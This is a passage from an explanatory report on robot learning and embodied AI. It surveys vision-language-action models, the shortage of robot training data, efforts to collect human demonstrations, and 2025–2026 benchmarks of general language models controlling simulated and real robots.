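Suppose the model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the value function might estimate a 5% chance of success for picking one up and 90% for finding one. Multiplying the probabilities gives scores of 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. Once it has found one, the scores change and it picks the sponge up.

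Giving the robot a better language model was enough to improve its performance. This was early evidence that knowledge from text is useful for physical tasks, but only for deciding the order of the steps. The robot could not wipe a table unless wiping was on its list of skills, however much text the language model had been trained on.

### Movements as tokens

A year later, Google DeepMind let a model produce the movements itself. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) started with a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and outputs text. They wrote each movement of the robot's arm as eight whole numbers. Six described the change in the hand's position and rotation, one the gripper, and one whether to stop. Each number had 256 possible values. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way in one step, for example, neighbouring values are about 0.4 millimetres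 apart.

The model now handled a movement like any other short string of tokens. The researchers trained it on robot recordings and on pictures and text from the web at the same time, so its training still included answering questions about pictures while it learned to move. This kind of policy became known as a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

RT-2 succeeded about 62% of the time with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, compared with 32% for RT-1, an earlier robot model from the same group. RT-1 was a much smaller network, so not all of the difference came from the web data. But when the researchers trained an RT-2 network from random weights on the robot recordings alone, it did very badly, so the web data clearly mattered. RT-2 also picked up a rock when asked for an object that could serve as a hammer, although nothing in the robot recordings had taught it that.

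RT-2 did not learn any new movements from the web. It could apply a familiar grasp to an unfamiliar object, but it could not wipe unless its training recordings included wiping. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) found a similar problem in later VLAs, which often reached for the right object in an unfamiliar scene but got the movement wrong.

### From a camera picture to a moving arm

RT-2's largest version produced only one to three commands per second, which is too slow to catch a slipping cup. *Helix*, a 2025 announcement by the American humanoid robot maker Figure, adds that movements are hard to write as tokens when a robot has as many joints as a humanoid. Later VLAs mostly output continuous motion instead. The π models of Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, are among the best known of these. By April 2026 the series had reached π0.7, which Ai, Amin and colleagues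 (2026) presented as a generalist model that people can steer.

The first model in the series, π0, shows how the method works. Suppose that it controls an arm with seven joints and a gripper, and that someone types "put the mug in the sink":

1. Software cuts each camera picture into 256 small squares, and a network turns each square into a list of numbers, much as it would a token. The words of the instruction and the current angles of the joints go in as well.
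2. The vision-language part of the network processes all of this together, which connects the word "mug" to the squares that show the mug.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts with 400 random numbers. They stand for the positions of the seven joints and the gripper at 50 moments over the next second.
4. The action expert predicts how all 400 numbers should change to become a sensible movement. The software makes a tenth of that change and asks again, ten times in all.
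5. The robot's motors follow the first part of the resulting movement. The cameras then take new pictures, and the process starts again.

The action expert learns step 4 from recorded demonstrations by a method called flow matching. The training program mixes a recorded movement a with random noise ε to get x = ta + (1 − t)ε, where t is between 0 and 1, and trains the network to predict the difference a − ε from x. If the correct number for the elbow is 0.5, the random one is 1.3 and t is 0.25, the network receives 1.1 and should output −0.8. In use, the software starts from 1.3 and takes ten steps of −0.08 to reach 0.5.

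Starting from random noise solves the problem that blurred the cup in video prediction. If half the demonstrators reached around the left side of a jug and half around the right, a network that predicted the average movement would hit the jug. A network that starts from noise produces a movement around one side or the other.

Humanoids also have to adjust their balance faster than a large network can run, so Figure's Helix 02 divides the work among three networks, as DonanımHaber's *Figure, devrimsel Helix 02'yi tanıttı* describes. The slowest interprets the scene and sets goals such as "walk to the dishwasher and open it". The next turns these goals into target joint positions 200 times a second, and the fastest adjusts the joints 1,000 times a second. The fastest network has only about 10 million weights and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. It learned entirely in simulation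 from over 1,000 hours of human motion. By the broader definition of embodiment, this network learned through a body, which the part of the robot that handles language didn't need to do.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Engineers could build language models because people had already put trillions of words online, but nobody had published records of joint angles on that scale. 1X (2026), a company that makes home robots, estimates that a vision-language-action model (VLA) needs tens of thousands of hours of costly robot data to learn tasks that people find simple.

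Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, put a number on the shortage in 2025. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, compared robot data with the data behind large vision-language models. As van der Hoeven, in *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap*, explains, the 100,000 years are the time a person would need to read a language model's training text. The figure is easy to reproduce:

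- Text: 20 trillion tokens × 0.75 words = 15 trillion words.
- Reading: 250 words a minute, day and night = about 131 million words a year.
- Time: 15 trillion ÷ 131 million = about 114,000 years.

LeCun's figure of 170,000 years was for half as much text, but his reader stopped after eight hours each day.

The figure of 100,000 years is a good illustration of how little robot data exists, but a poor estimate of how much a robot needs. It measures data in reading time, and a person reads only about 15,000 words in an hour, while a robot that receives 50 commands a second records 180,000 commands, along with hours of video from several cameras. A robot that starts from a pretrained model also doesn't have to relearn what a mug is, and V-JEPA 2 managed some simple tasks after 62 hours of robot data.

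Roboticists disagree about how to close the gap. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA are among those who expect the approach that worked for chatbots to produce humanoids that can do surgery or serve as butlers within a few years. Goldberg does not expect this. An abstract of his talk at NYU lists three ways researchers are already trying to get more data and adds a fourth, collecting it from robots doing paid work. Those robots must first be good enough to sell, so he wants engineers to use conventional methods to make them work well enough.

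His best evidence is a robot he helped design, which Ambi Robotics says has sorted over 100 million packages. He also argues that simple grippers often do better than hands modelled on human ones, according to an outline of his interview on The Investor's Podcast, *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg*. BMW's experience with an older Figure humanoid also fits his view. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts during a ten-month pilot in a car factory, where BMW had put up extra barriers and improved the 5G network.

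These robots succeeded because people had arranged the workplace around them. That makes good business sense, but a robot may not learn much about making a bed from handling 100 million packages. Goldberg's plan would need a long series of profitable robots, each a little more versatile than the last, before the data covered an ordinary home.

Simulation avoids the need for both. The research institute Ai2 trained a robot model called MolmoBot entirely in simulation, with over 230,000 indoor scenes and 130,000 objects to draw on. The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation* reports that it can pick up and place real objects and open real drawers and doors without any data from a real robot. If this keeps working, the shortage matters much less. But drawers and doors are among the easier things to simulate because they keep their shape and move in only one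 way, whereas a towel can crumple into many shapes.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who built the can-collecting robot Herbert in the 1980s, thinks companies are also collecting the wrong kind of data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that humanoids will not learn to use their hands well, even if investors spend billions on training them. Video shows where a person's fingers go, but not how hard they press or when something begins to slip. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks points to an experiment in which a person picked up and lit a match, then tried again with numb fingertips. The second attempt took about four times as long, although the person could see just as well.

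He adds that machine learning's great successes, such as speech recognition, depended on decades of work on recording and processing the data. Engineers knew how to capture speech because they had been building telephones and recorders for people. They have no such tradition for touch, so it isn't obvious what a robot should record.

This is a better argument than most of those for embodiment, because it identifies the missing information and explains why the web doesn't contain it. But companies can also use it to decide what data to collect, and some have started. Tech Edition's *Human Archive bets on India's gig economy* describes a startup that records workers in India with several cameras, motion capture and force feedback. Helix 02 has fingertip sensors that, according to DonanımHaber, can detect a force of three grams. In demonstrations it has unscrewed a bottle cap, taken a single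 pill out of a box and pushed exactly 5 millilitres out of a syringe. The demonstrations don't show how often the robot fails. They partly support Brooks, because the robot used touch, but they count against his prediction that today's humanoids won't become dexterous.

Sight can also replace some touch. For many years, surgeons operated through robots that gave them no feeling of force, and they learned to judge force by watching the tissue stretch. But they had all handled things with their own fingers first, so they may have known what to look for.

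Even if Brooks is completely right, it doesn't follow that advanced AI is impossible without embodied learning (claim 3). He shows that a robot needs data about touch, but it could get that data from sensors on a person's hand, without having touched anything itself.

### People paid to supply the data

The most direct way to get robot data is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while software records what the cameras see and how the joints move. In July 2026, the startup Tau Robotics began offering a cleaning service in San Francisco that collects data this way. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* quotes Tau's chief executive as saying that a human operator and AI jointly control each robot. One operator watches the cameras throughout the visit. Customers can't opt out of the recording, and Tau trains its models on the unaltered footage,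 including people's faces.

A reporter from MIT Technology Review tried the service, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). On the first visit, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. Tau blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Tau says the robot can vacuum and mop without human help, but copies an operator's motions for jobs such as making beds. The price has risen from $30 for an hour with one robot to $60 for a weekly visit with two, or $100 for a single visit.

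The robot that left the taps dripping was controlled by a person, who knew what a tap is and that it should be off. Better understanding would therefore not have fixed everything that went wrong. Some of it probably came from the robot's claw hands, the delay in the connection or the lack of touch. The same caution applies to LeCun's observation that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can, because a 10-year-old working with Tau's claws and a video link might also have trouble with the dishes.

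Teleoperation is also slow. Each hour of data requires a robot and at least an hour of a person's work, and Tau has completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. Exame's *Figure paga pessoas para dobrar roupa e lavar louça* (2026) reports that Figure pays operators by the hour to guide its robots in shifts of up to eight hours, some at night.

Filming people without a robot is much cheaper. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) describes workers who strap a smartphone to their heads and record themselves as they cook, clean or look after pets. Micro1 has about 4,000 of these workers in 71 countries, and they send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month. A vice president there thinks robots will need "probably billions of hours". Another company found that only about half of the footage it received was usable. *Robotics companies pay people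 to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) reports that a staffing app best known for supplying line cooks now also pays people to wear a camera while they do tasks.

Figure runs the largest of these projects that has published its numbers. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports over 16 million uploaded videos from an app with 264,000 downloads. The company says it has paid contributors $15 million, or a little under a dollar per video. By late September, 86,000 people were taking part each week, and the dataset was growing by about 35 minutes of video every second, according to Леви's column *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. That works out to about four hours of video a week from each person. At this rate, Figure would collect 100,000 years of video in just under 50 years.

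A film of someone folding a towel doesn't record the angles of their fingers, which the towel often hides, so other companies give people a device that measures the movement. *Xiaomi Robotics 1* describes training on over 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, which people use in place of their fingers. The Chinese startup LiberAI uses a glove that weighs 131 grams and is 0.3 millimetres thick. The glove records the hand's position while one camera films from the wearer's viewpoint and two more film from the wrists, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026).

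### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure published the clearest test so far of whether recordings of people help a robot. The company designed, ran and scored the test itself. Its robots had to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data.

The main comparison was between policies that started from random weights and policies that started from Helix 2.5, a model pretrained on Index. Figure trained both sets on the same recordings of the three chores, which came from other places. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that the network design, training settings and blind evaluations were also the same.

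A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. It had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, for instance, with a limit of one minute per toy. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial was a failure. 박정환 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary of Figure's own write-up, gives the counts:

| Task | Without pretraining on Index | With pretraining on Index |
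|---|---|---|
| Fold towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidy toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the first total as 9%, but the counts come to 8.3%.

The test gave no partial credit, so these percentages understate how well the robots handled single objects. If every toy is equally difficult and the robot has 14 to pick up, a 40% success rate means it gets each toy right about 94% of the time, and a 5% rate means about 81%. Pretraining on Index therefore removed roughly two thirds of the errors per toy, which is a large improvement but smaller than the rise from 5% to 40% suggests. LeCun's formula for compounding errors fits this test better than it fits language models, although a robot can often pick up a toy it has dropped.

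Figure calls the result zero-shot, meaning that the homes and objects were new, but the robots had trained on all three chores. Each chore had its own policy, so no single policy could do them all. Index also includes people doing these chores. According to Infobae, no evaluation task makes up more than 1.9% of it, but at the September rate, 1.9% of one day's uploads would be over 900 hours.

Helix 2.5 also departs from the usual way of building a VLA. The previous version, Helix 02, started from a pretrained vision-language model, whereas Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 from random weights on Index alone. The experiment therefore shows how much recordings of human behaviour help, but not how much language does. It does suggest that a robot can learn household chores without being built on a language model, at least if it doesn't have to do anything else.

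In a separate experiment, Figure trained four models, each on twice as much Index data as the one before. Each model was better than the last at predicting actions in recordings it hadn't seen, and Figure very accurately predicted the score of the model trained on the most data from the scores of the other three. That gives the company a good reason to keep buying video. But nobody yet knows how much better a model's predictions must get before it can reliably pick up all 14 toys.

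### Liber-0 and sixty random tasks

Figure's test used three chores that it had trained for. In November 2026, LiberAI tested its model Liber-0 on tasks for which it had collected no robot demonstrations. Like Figure, LiberAI ran the test itself, but GPT-6 generated the 60 tasks at random, which made it harder to pick only easy ones.

Liber-0 is a world-action model, meaning it learns to predict both the next camera images and what movement to make. LiberAI pretrained it on over 2.2 million hours of human activity, or about 250 years. The model learned first from video alone, then from video and actions together, and finally from a mixture with more glove recordings and teleoperation. LiberAI also built the robot to suit the data, with slim forearms, wrists that bend like a person's, and cameras in the same positions as the ones used with the glove, so its camera images look much like a glove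 wearer's view.

The robot attempted each task ten times. 智东西's *清华00后博士，发世界模型，真机成绩远超GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, gives these results:

| Type of task (20 each) | Success |
|---|---|
| Pick something up and put it somewhere | 63.5% |
| Another short action | 34.0% |
| Several steps | 10.5% |
| All 60 tasks | 36.0% |

This test is probably closer than Figure's to what people imagine a household robot doing, and the success rate is correspondingly lower. A robot that fails nine out of ten multi-step jobs is not much use in a kitchen. Still, completing more than a third of a random list of tasks without task-specific robot demonstrations is well beyond RT-2, which could only reuse the movements in its robot recordings.

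LiberAI also reports that a model trained on the glove recordings and only a quarter of the robot data did better than one trained on all of the robot data and no glove recordings. Gloves could make the data gap much cheaper to close, because a glove costs far less than a robot and its wearer can work at normal speed.

Some robots can now learn from a single demonstration. Generalist AI, another robotics company, tested its model GEN-1.5 on ten short tasks, such as opening a zip. A person demonstrated each task for 3 to 12 seconds. The robot then succeeded 59% of the time on average, with no change to its weights, according to Assodigitale's *Generalist AI presenta GEN-1.5, il modello robotico che impara da una dimostrazione* (2026). After a little extra training on 10 to 50 demonstrations, the average rose to 83%. The company says performance is still modest, and the tasks last only seconds.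 But chatbots became able to learn a task from one example in much the same way, after pretraining on enough varied text.

### What web data and recorded movement each add

The best evidence on how web data compares with robot data comes from a 2025 experiment with π0.5. Physical Intelligence trained several versions, each without one part of the usual data, and measured how often the robot went for the object it had been told to move:

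| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 94% |
| Without web data | 86% | 80% |
| Without data from other types of robot | 74% | 67% |
| Without data from stationary robots in many other homes | 66% | 33% |

Web data made no difference with familiar objects but helped with new ones, as with RT-2's rock. Robot data from other homes helped much more in both cases. The full model did better with new objects than with familiar ones, which is hard to explain except by chance or by the new objects being easier, so small differences in the table mean little. The comparison also underestimates the effect of web data, because even the version trained without it started from a vision-language model that had already learned from the web.

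The two kinds of data can also make each other more useful. In another experiment, Physical Intelligence trained models on robot data and then gave them recordings of people. Models with little robot training represented a human hand and a robot gripper quite differently. With more varied robot training, the two representations became similar, even though the recordings of people were the same. So a model may need some robot training before it can learn much from recordings of people.

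These results support a weaker version of claim 3. Text and pictures from the web have not been enough for reliable physical skill, and recordings of movement add something missing from them. But most of these recordings show what people did with their own hands or by controlling a robot. The robots copied them and learned rather little from the consequences of their own actions, which suggests that robots can acquire a lot of physical skill without much embodied learning. The results can't yet show whether copying will take a robot from 56% to 99%, or whether the last part of that improvement needs practice.

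In a more direct test of what a language model can do without recorded robot movements, LiberAI had GPT-6 Astra control the same robot on the same 60 tasks. The model succeeded 5% of the time.

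## General language models put in control of robots, 2025 to 2026

In other tests that autumn, GPT-6 Astra did much better than the 5% it scored on LiberAI's robot, completing 57% of the tasks in a simulated benchmark and putting a real block into a bowl 95% of the time. Differences in the robots and tasks explain some of this, but the control interface, the level at which a model commands a robot, also differed. Depending on the interface, a model may have to set the force in every joint many times a second, or it may be able to write "walk to the table" and leave the walking to other software.

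Claim 1 is that language models cannot act physically. The obvious test is to connect a robot to a model that was not built for robotics. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with models that take in images as well as text.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers, none with much experience with robots, into two teams of four and asked each team to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball (*Project Fetch*, 2025). Only one team could use Claude. In the first phase, the teams steered the robot with the manufacturer's handheld controller. In the second, they had to connect their own computers to it, get data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write their own program for steering it. In the third, the robot had to find and fetch the ball by itself.

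The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. Neither team's robot fetched the ball on its own. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to do this, and some are wrongly described online. The team without Claude believed one of the wrong descriptions, so it gave up on the easiest method, and it needed a hint from the organisers. It wrote its steering program faster than the team with Claude, but the program showed the operator only occasional still pictures.

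An experiment with two teams on one day can't measure Claude's advantage precisely. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it may have done worse than people who had never relied on it.

At that time Claude could not do the job alone. When Anthropic let Opus 4.1 try without people, it got stuck on connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, a follow-up published in June 2026, repeated the attempt with Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands, but otherwise didn't help. For the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the times were:

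| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.7 also needed about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude, but it couldn't fetch the ball either. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to get it there. People using the handheld controller had fetched the ball after some practice, by watching where it rolled and adjusting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the robot's body was capable of the task.

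The tasks that Opus 4.7 finished quickly were mostly software tasks, such as reading the camera and detecting a ball. The robot could already walk. The experiment shows that a model can take control of an unfamiliar robot within minutes, which disproves claim 1 if the claim means that a language model can have no physical effect. It shows much less about physical skill, because the model failed the only task that depended on reacting to a moving object.

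### Four ways to control the same robot

A month later, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, compared control interfaces systematically. They tested twelve models from five providers, mostly on simulated robots. These included a robot dog with 12 joints, a humanoid with 29 and an arm fixed to a base. The four main interfaces were:

1. Direct control. The model chooses a force or movement, receives the result and chooses the next one.
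2. Written code. The model writes a program that reads the robot's sensors and sets the forces. The program might push harder with the left legs when the body tips left, for example. It then runs without the model.
3. Training a policy. The model designs a small neural network, the reward and the practice environment, and the network learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator.
4. Supervising a pretrained policy. Another network already knows how to move, and the model gives it instructions or checks its proposals.

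Current models are too slow to control a legged robot directly in real time. Berman and colleagues estimate that this takes about 83 commands per second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so a robot that started to fall would hit the floor before the next command arrived. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while the model worked out each command, and their results show what a model could do if it were much faster.

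Opus 4.6 could keep the robot dog balanced but could not make it stand up. The humanoid was harder. No model ever got it up from the floor, although newer models were better at keeping it balanced if it started upright.

Having the model write code removes the problem of speed, because the program can run as fast as the robot needs. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model in the study, all wrote programs that balanced the robot dog for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote programs about as good, although both models were far worse at choosing the forces themselves. These two models may have learned a good deal about balance that they could express in a program but not in a sequence of single commands.

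However, only a few models achieved robust balance on the first attempt, and when the robot dog could also start on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

Training a policy proved harder for most models than writing a controller. They had to decide what to reward and how to use limited practice time, and a mistake in either could ruin the result. On simple control problems, nearly all of them did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a controller in code. Given a graphics processor and four hours to train a legged robot, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview produced the best policies. The robot dog could learn to stand up, but the humanoid could not.

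Nvidia has tried a similar approach on real robot arms. *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties* describes ENPIRE, a harness in which coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI refine the policies that guide the robots. The agents test policies on several arms at once, read the logs after a failure and change the training code.

This interface makes it harder to assess claim 3, that advanced AI requires embodied learning, because only the part that controls movement learns through a body, as with Helix 02's fastest network. If the two parts together can eventually do everything a person can, embodied learning will have been necessary for physical skill, but the part that reasons will have learned without a body.

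### Kitchen tasks with a robot arm

A fixed arm can't fall over, so a slow controller does less harm. Berman and colleagues didn't pause the simulator for the arm. They used LIBERO, a set of kitchen-like tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The model received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, and output a hand movement.

Several models never succeeded, and the most successful, Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of its 200 attempts (5.5%). The newer models usually failed later in the task than the older ones, after reaching the right object and sometimes gripping it.

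The researchers gave the models a simple cursor, a small red X on the picture from the gripper's camera. A model could move the X and ask what object was at that point and how far away it was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success on ten of the tasks rose from 3 of 50 attempts (6%) to 16 of 50 (32%). Every other model also improved a lot.

The cursor helped by showing the model where things were, not by making the gripper more sensitive or the model faster. Most of the other visual aids, including a picture coloured by distance and another with every object labelled, contained similar information but barely helped. The models seem to have needed a specific measurement at the moment they requested it.

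In another test, Berman and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions of the scene. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, so they must have been poor at getting spatial detail from images. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, and Gemini 3.1's score fell more, so the newer models were using something in the pictures that the descriptions left out. This fits the word-rating studies, in which images helped where one would expect. It also suggests that claim 2, that language models do not understand physical things, partly reflects a problem with vision that developers are gradually fixing.

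### Why supervision helped only on new tasks

The models did much better when they supervised MolmoAct, a VLA trained to move a robot arm. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. But on the familiar LIBERO tasks, every model had a lower success rate than MolmoAct alone.

Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that MolmoAct alone succeeds in 86% of attempts on LIBERO. Over 100 attempts, a language model supervising it could rescue at most the 14 that would have failed, but could ruin any of the 86 that would have succeeded. The supervisor therefore needs very good judgment to raise the success rate. Mythos Preview was the best model at controlling the arm directly, but it did worse as a supervisor than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overruled MolmoAct too often.

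The researchers then invented three similar tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, so interference couldn't make the result worse. Several models did better than MolmoAct, but only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of the tasks. Its readiness to overrule the policy probably helped it on these new tasks and hurt it on familiar ones. Each model made only 36 attempts, so the exact differences are uncertain.

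A useful supervisor has to detect failures and correct them. Some older models accepted about as many of MolmoAct's proposals on the new tasks as on the familiar ones, so they apparently didn't detect that it was failing. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted far fewer proposals on the new tasks, so they did detect that something was wrong, but they often couldn't correct it.

### Models that lose track of where they are

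Berman and colleagues also let models steer the robot dog through a pretrained walking policy. The model chose how fast the dog should move forwards, move sideways or turn, and the policy moved the legs. On eleven simulated navigation tasks, Mythos Preview again scored highest, with 54 out of 100.

The models could walk the robot to a visible target but did badly when they had to remember a route or work out the robot's position. Adding a compass heading in degrees to each picture helped every model, while a view from behind the robot helped only the strongest ones.

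Tests with a real robot dog went wrong in similar ways. Opus 4.6 detected a small bin ahead, classed it as safely to one side and walked the robot into it, dragging the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast detected the target table's reflection in a glass door and drove the robot straight at the door until somebody stopped it. No model completed one loop of the office corridors, whatever help the researchers gave it. Some walked the robot past the opening where it should have turned. Others wrongly inferred that the robot had already turned into a corridor, turned it again and sent it back the way it had come.

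Wheels make movement easier but don't solve this problem. Spinelli and Martins had GPT-5.1 look for a toy penguin with a small wheeled robot. When the robot drove too far forward and lost sight of the penguin, the model correctly inferred that the penguin was now to the left and turned that way. But later it turned too little, detected a second penguin in the background and drove to that one. The robot touched a penguin in four of five attempts and knocked one over in two.

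These are mistakes about the world, so better motors wouldn't fix them, but a map might prevent them. A lack of touch may not be the cause, since people with a good sense of touch can also get lost in an unfamiliar building.

### How much the models learned from practice

For one of their simple tests, Berman and colleagues invented a pinball-like game in which a model had to keep a ball in the air. On average, most models did about equally well on their first attempts. The newer models did better because they improved more in later attempts. This is embodied learning in the broad sense that includes simulated bodies, but the models' weights didn't change, so what they learned was temporary.

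The models also learned from practice in a simulated L-shaped corridor. They received a map but no camera images, and had to write all the robot dog's commands in advance. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, while the Opus models needed several. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after twenty practice runs. They had learned the commands for a short route without becoming good at planning routes.

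The models made little use of their earlier experience with the arm. When Berman and colleagues deleted most of the record of an attempt, keeping the first ten turns and the last six or twelve, only Opus 4.6 got significantly worse, and some models improved. A robot that works in one kitchen for a year will need a better way to retain what it has learned.

### GPT-6 Astra changes the results

Two months after "Claude plays robotics", OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which could control a robot arm directly far better than its predecessors. When Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots independently, asked models to put a block into a bowl, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%, according to Understanding Robots.

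*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports results on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks. Astra completed 57.1% of them, compared with 28.0% for π0.5, the best VLA on the list. With ten times the standard budget, Astra reached 69.2%.

So a general-purpose model beat policies built to control robots, though the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) also found Astra far ahead of specialised policies, but those policies had not received the extra training that robot makers normally give a policy for its particular job. LiberAI's 5% came under conditions that favoured its own model, since the company had designed its robot to suit the model's training data.

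The choice of tasks also affects how models rank. Astra briefly had the highest average on another simulated benchmark, RoboDojo. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra excelled at tasks that required some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It did badly at precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack, where the best specialised policies were stronger. With a few more tasks of that kind, Astra might not have ranked first.

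*Embo-Harness* (2026) concludes that knowledge specific to robots isn't the main reason Astra is good at controlling them. The evidence is indirect, because nobody outside OpenAI can check everything Astra trained on. If Astra had memorised how robots move, it should have done well when it had to choose joint positions. When it did this on 20 of the RoboLab tasks, it succeeded 20.0% of the time, about 23 percentage points less than in the comparison setup. It succeeded 40.0% of the time when it wrote out several steps of a movement at once.

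This counts against a strong form of claim 3, because a model that has learned mostly from human writing and pictures can look at a new scene, move an arm, see that it missed and correct itself. But this doesn't show that the same training can produce every skill people have with their hands. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by a team at the robotics company Galbot, reports a similar gap. Astra successfully followed navigation instructions 92% of the time, but it struggled to coordinate a robot hand's fingers around an object when it controlled the hand directly.

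Success rates have risen quickly from one model to the next. *VIA* (2026) gave unmodified coding agents a visual interface for controlling robots. Three OpenAI models of increasing strength succeeded 38%, 73% and 100% of the time, and most successful attempts cost a few dollars. Adding a short plain-text list of example positions raised one agent's success rate on simulated tasks from 62% to 76%.

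Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, measured how quickly models improved at controlling real robot arms. From July to October 2026, performance on their benchmark rose at a rate that would double it every 53.9 days, or increase it nearly fivefold in four months. The best speed rose by a factor of 4.4 and the lowest cost fell by a factor of 6.2. The models were still too imprecise and inefficient to finish the tasks within a practical number of actions. Four months is also a short period for projecting a trend, particularly when it includes the release of Astra.

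In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, lists three common objections to language models as robot controllers: they are slow, they have poor spatial intelligence, and they don't understand causes and physics well enough. He thinks all three are weakening, and that this could change how robotics spreads. If he is right, a company could make an existing robot much more capable by connecting it to a model over the internet, without changing its body. He accepts that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems.

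### A simulated humanoid with chores to do

In November 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested nine newer models on a robot that is harder to control. Its benchmark, AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, has them control a simulated Unitree G1, the same humanoid that no model could get to stand up in July. This time a separate controller keeps the robot balanced, so the models only have to direct where it goes and what it does with its hands. They do this by writing and running code.

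The test covers ten household and industrial tasks. A model first practises each task five times (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It can keep only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. This is a sensible way to test learning from experience, because a program that works only in the practice room will fail.

Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, an eWeek report, gives the average scores out of 100:

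| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Its score of 71.0 is higher because the scores include partial credit. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. GPT-6.2 Astra also excelled at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. If it completed all 40 attempts at those four tasks, it completed only 21 of the 60 attempts at the other six.

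No model put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together got five dishes into the rack. They sometimes moved a box onto a shelf, but only by squeezing it between the robot's palms. In a separate test with a fragile dish, seven models broke it at least once, even though the instructions included a warning.

The balance controller explains much of the difference from July, when models had to manage the humanoid's whole body. The models had also improved. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 25 points more than GPT-6 Astra, which was less than three months old, and Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as much as Fable 5.1.

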